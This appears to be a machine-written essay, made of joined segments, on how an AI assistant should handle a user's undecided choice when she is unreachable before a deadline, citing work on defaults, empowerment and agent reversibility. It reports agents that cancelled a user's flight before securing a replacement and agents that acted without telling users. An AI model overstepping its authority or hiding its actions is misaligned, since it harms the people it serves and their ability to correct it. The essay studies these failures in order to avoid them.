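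But forcing a choice is also the riskier policy. Compared with everyone getting their preferred rate at no cost, the 6% default loses the equivalent of 0.4% to 0.5% of pay, whatever the real share, *π*, is. Forcing a choice loses between 0% and 4.4%, depending on *π*. If every value of *π* from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the expected losses would be 0.4% for the default and 2.3% for forcing a choice. The case for forcing a choice is weaker still if employees who choose for themselves tend to save too little.

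In the model, each person has a best option and can get it by opting out. Ana has no best option, so she can't get this benefit, which is the main one in the model. Choosing for herself could still be valuable because she can commit to one of her values, which her assistant can't do for her. The effort of choosing matters for her as it does for the employees. Eight hours of thought is very little for a decision about emigrating but far too much for one about trains. An assistant should therefore use defaults freely for small open choices and make some effort to get the person's answer on large ones.

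One way to force a choice is to set a default so bad that everyone opts out. The assistant could warn Ana that it will give up both the post and her visits to her father unless she replies. This works only on people who can respond. Ana's phone is off, so the threat wouldn't prompt her to choose, and the assistant would then have to carry it out or back down.

### When an AI system should not guess

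In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered a more ambitious form of acting for people who haven't chosen. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should do roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. He begins with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B.

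Yudkowsky defines two ways a volition can fail to give an answer. *Spread* is the extent to which it is unpredictable, intractable or random, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Ana has spread if some ways of extrapolating her values lead to her taking the post and others to her staying. She also has muddle if she would regret either outcome. She can accept a default more easily if she has spread without muddle, because she might then be content with either result.

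Yudkowsky's term "spread" covers both open choices and outcomes that are already determined but unknown or too hard to compute. The difference matters if the assistant could find out more. By Friday morning it can't, and in either case it has no answer to act on.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait when the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made. He also wants it to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should not guess, but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. Yudkowsky revised some of this while he was still writing, noting that the essay was already obsolete and moving the rules about how much agreement is needed out of the AI's initial design.

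Requiring more agreement for a stronger intervention is still a good idea. As the example of the paid flights home showed, a small error about the limits of Ana's admissible range can overturn some agreed verdicts. Such a verdict may be enough for the assistant to book a laboratory visit, which Ana could cancel, but it is weak grounds for signing a contract.

Yudkowsky's advice to wait is harder to apply when there is a deadline. Suspending a project usually leaves things as they were, but if Ana's assistant waits until Monday, she loses the post.

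*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar idea into a test for language models. The model should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. If each possible preference could be satisfied but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If the request can't be satisfied at all, it should propose the least burdensome change to the constraints. The tasks include scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. Models that chose correctly among the three responses did not always produce a usable action, question or proposal. By this rule, Ana's assistant should ask her, but the rule doesn't cover what to do when she can't answer.

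*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine what to do. It warns that an assistant built on these models might act without authority and present the result as what the user wanted.

### Keeping options open

If the assistant can't tell which option Ana will want, it can try to make sure she still has both when she returns. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends this when estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain or in conflict, and says that the less confident a system is, the more it should favour actions that preserve the person's ability to shape her own future. Researchers call that ability "empowerment" and often measure it by how strongly a person's actions influence which future states she can reach. The paper says a system should also consider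 how its actions affect what she comes to believe and want. For example, six months abroad might leave Ana legally free to return but no longer inclined to.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to writing code. It trains an assistant to write only the predictable parts and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Ana's assistant could draft her reply to the employer in the same way. It could write the thanks and the questions about housing, which belong in the letter whatever she decides, and stop before the sentence where she says yes or no.

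Simply counting reachable futures would value the option of moving to a random city as much as that of staying near Ana's father. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) counts a person's power to bring about any conditions she might want, to avoid guessing her goals. That is sensible when the person is a stranger, but an assistant that knows Ana's admissible weightings can be more selective and protect the options that rank first under at least one of them. If it can't keep every option open, it should give up the fifty other vacancies before this one.

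Keeping Ana's options open can also limit other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to increase one user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. While the post is on hold, the runner-up doesn't know whether to accept another job. Ana's father may also have to decide about sheltered housing before he knows whether she will be nearby. The longer she keeps both options open, the more the delay harms them.

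Designers of AI agents have mostly approached reversibility by controlling what an agent *does*. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that were asked to change a user's flight and cancelled the original booking before finding that there was no suitable replacement, which left the user without a flight. Ana's assistant would make the same mistake if it gave notice on her flat before the new contract arrived. *Magentic-UI* (2025) guards against this. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a language model decides whether to ask about actions that are possibly irreversible.

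This is a good safeguard against rash actions, but it would not help on Friday, because letting an offer lapse involves no action that would trigger the check. An assistant needs to treat an approaching deadline like a proposed action, and ask well beforehand whether the person accepts what will happen if nobody acts.

### Telling the person what the default is

An option to reverse something is useless to a person who doesn't know that anything has happened. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) suggests that this is a practical risk, because agents may treat reversibility as permission to act and then not tell the user. The tests gave agents incomplete results from their tools. In one version, replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one made four of 13 agents act more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another version, 12 of the 13 acted, and 11 of those told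 the user in at most half of the cases.

Disclosure is most useful before the deadline. On Monday, the assistant could have told Ana that the offer would lapse on Friday and asked what to do if it couldn't reach her. People who can't decide between two options may still have firm views about defaults. Ana might say "never sign anything for me", or "if in doubt, keep the job open". An instruction like this gives the assistant authority to act, even though it doesn't settle whether going is better.

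Goldin and Reck note that people may take a default as advice, even when whoever set it knows nothing about what suits them. The assistant should therefore explain where the default came from. For example, it could say "The employer treats silence as a refusal", which is accurate, rather than "I've assumed you'll stay", which would sound like a judgment about what the person wants.

### Friday at noon

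If Ana left no instruction, the assistant can decline, accept or ask for more time. Declining would close one of her two options at least as soon as silence would. No agreed verdict supports declining, and if she approved of it later, that might be only because she had got used to it. The assistant also has no reason to decline early, since the employer might extend the deadline without being asked.

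Accepting has the same problem in reverse, and it also makes a promise in Ana's name. The employer would turn away the other candidates and might start arranging a visa. If she then withdrew, she would be breaking a commitment she had not made herself.

Asking for another week is the best of the three. It is at least as good as silence on every admissible weighting, because if the employer refuses, Ana is where silence would have left her, and if the employer agrees, she can still go or stay. This assumes that a polite request won't annoy the employer and that another week of being torn won't do her much harm. The assistant should send the request on Thursday, so that if the employer refuses, the offer is still open until noon. It can say that Ana is unavailable because of an emergency, without mentioning her father or hinting that she is likely to accept.

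But it can't keep asking for extensions. After the third, the employer will probably give the job to someone else, which has the same result as declining the offer.

If the employer refuses even the first extension, the assistant could offer a provisional acceptance, as long as it says plainly that Ana hasn't confirmed it and may withdraw. This would in effect give her more time. If the employer insists on a binding answer, the assistant should let the offer lapse, because a binding acceptance would place obligations on her without her authority and lead other people to rely on them. Caution isn't the reason, since the post may be gone for good and Ana may be furious. If she had told the assistant on Monday to do whatever was needed to keep the job open, it should accept.

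The assistant should tell her what happened as soon as she turns on her phone, and whether there is still time to change it. If the offer has lapsed, it could ask the employer whether the post is still vacant. It shouldn't record that she put her father before her work, because she was at the hospital and didn't choose anything.
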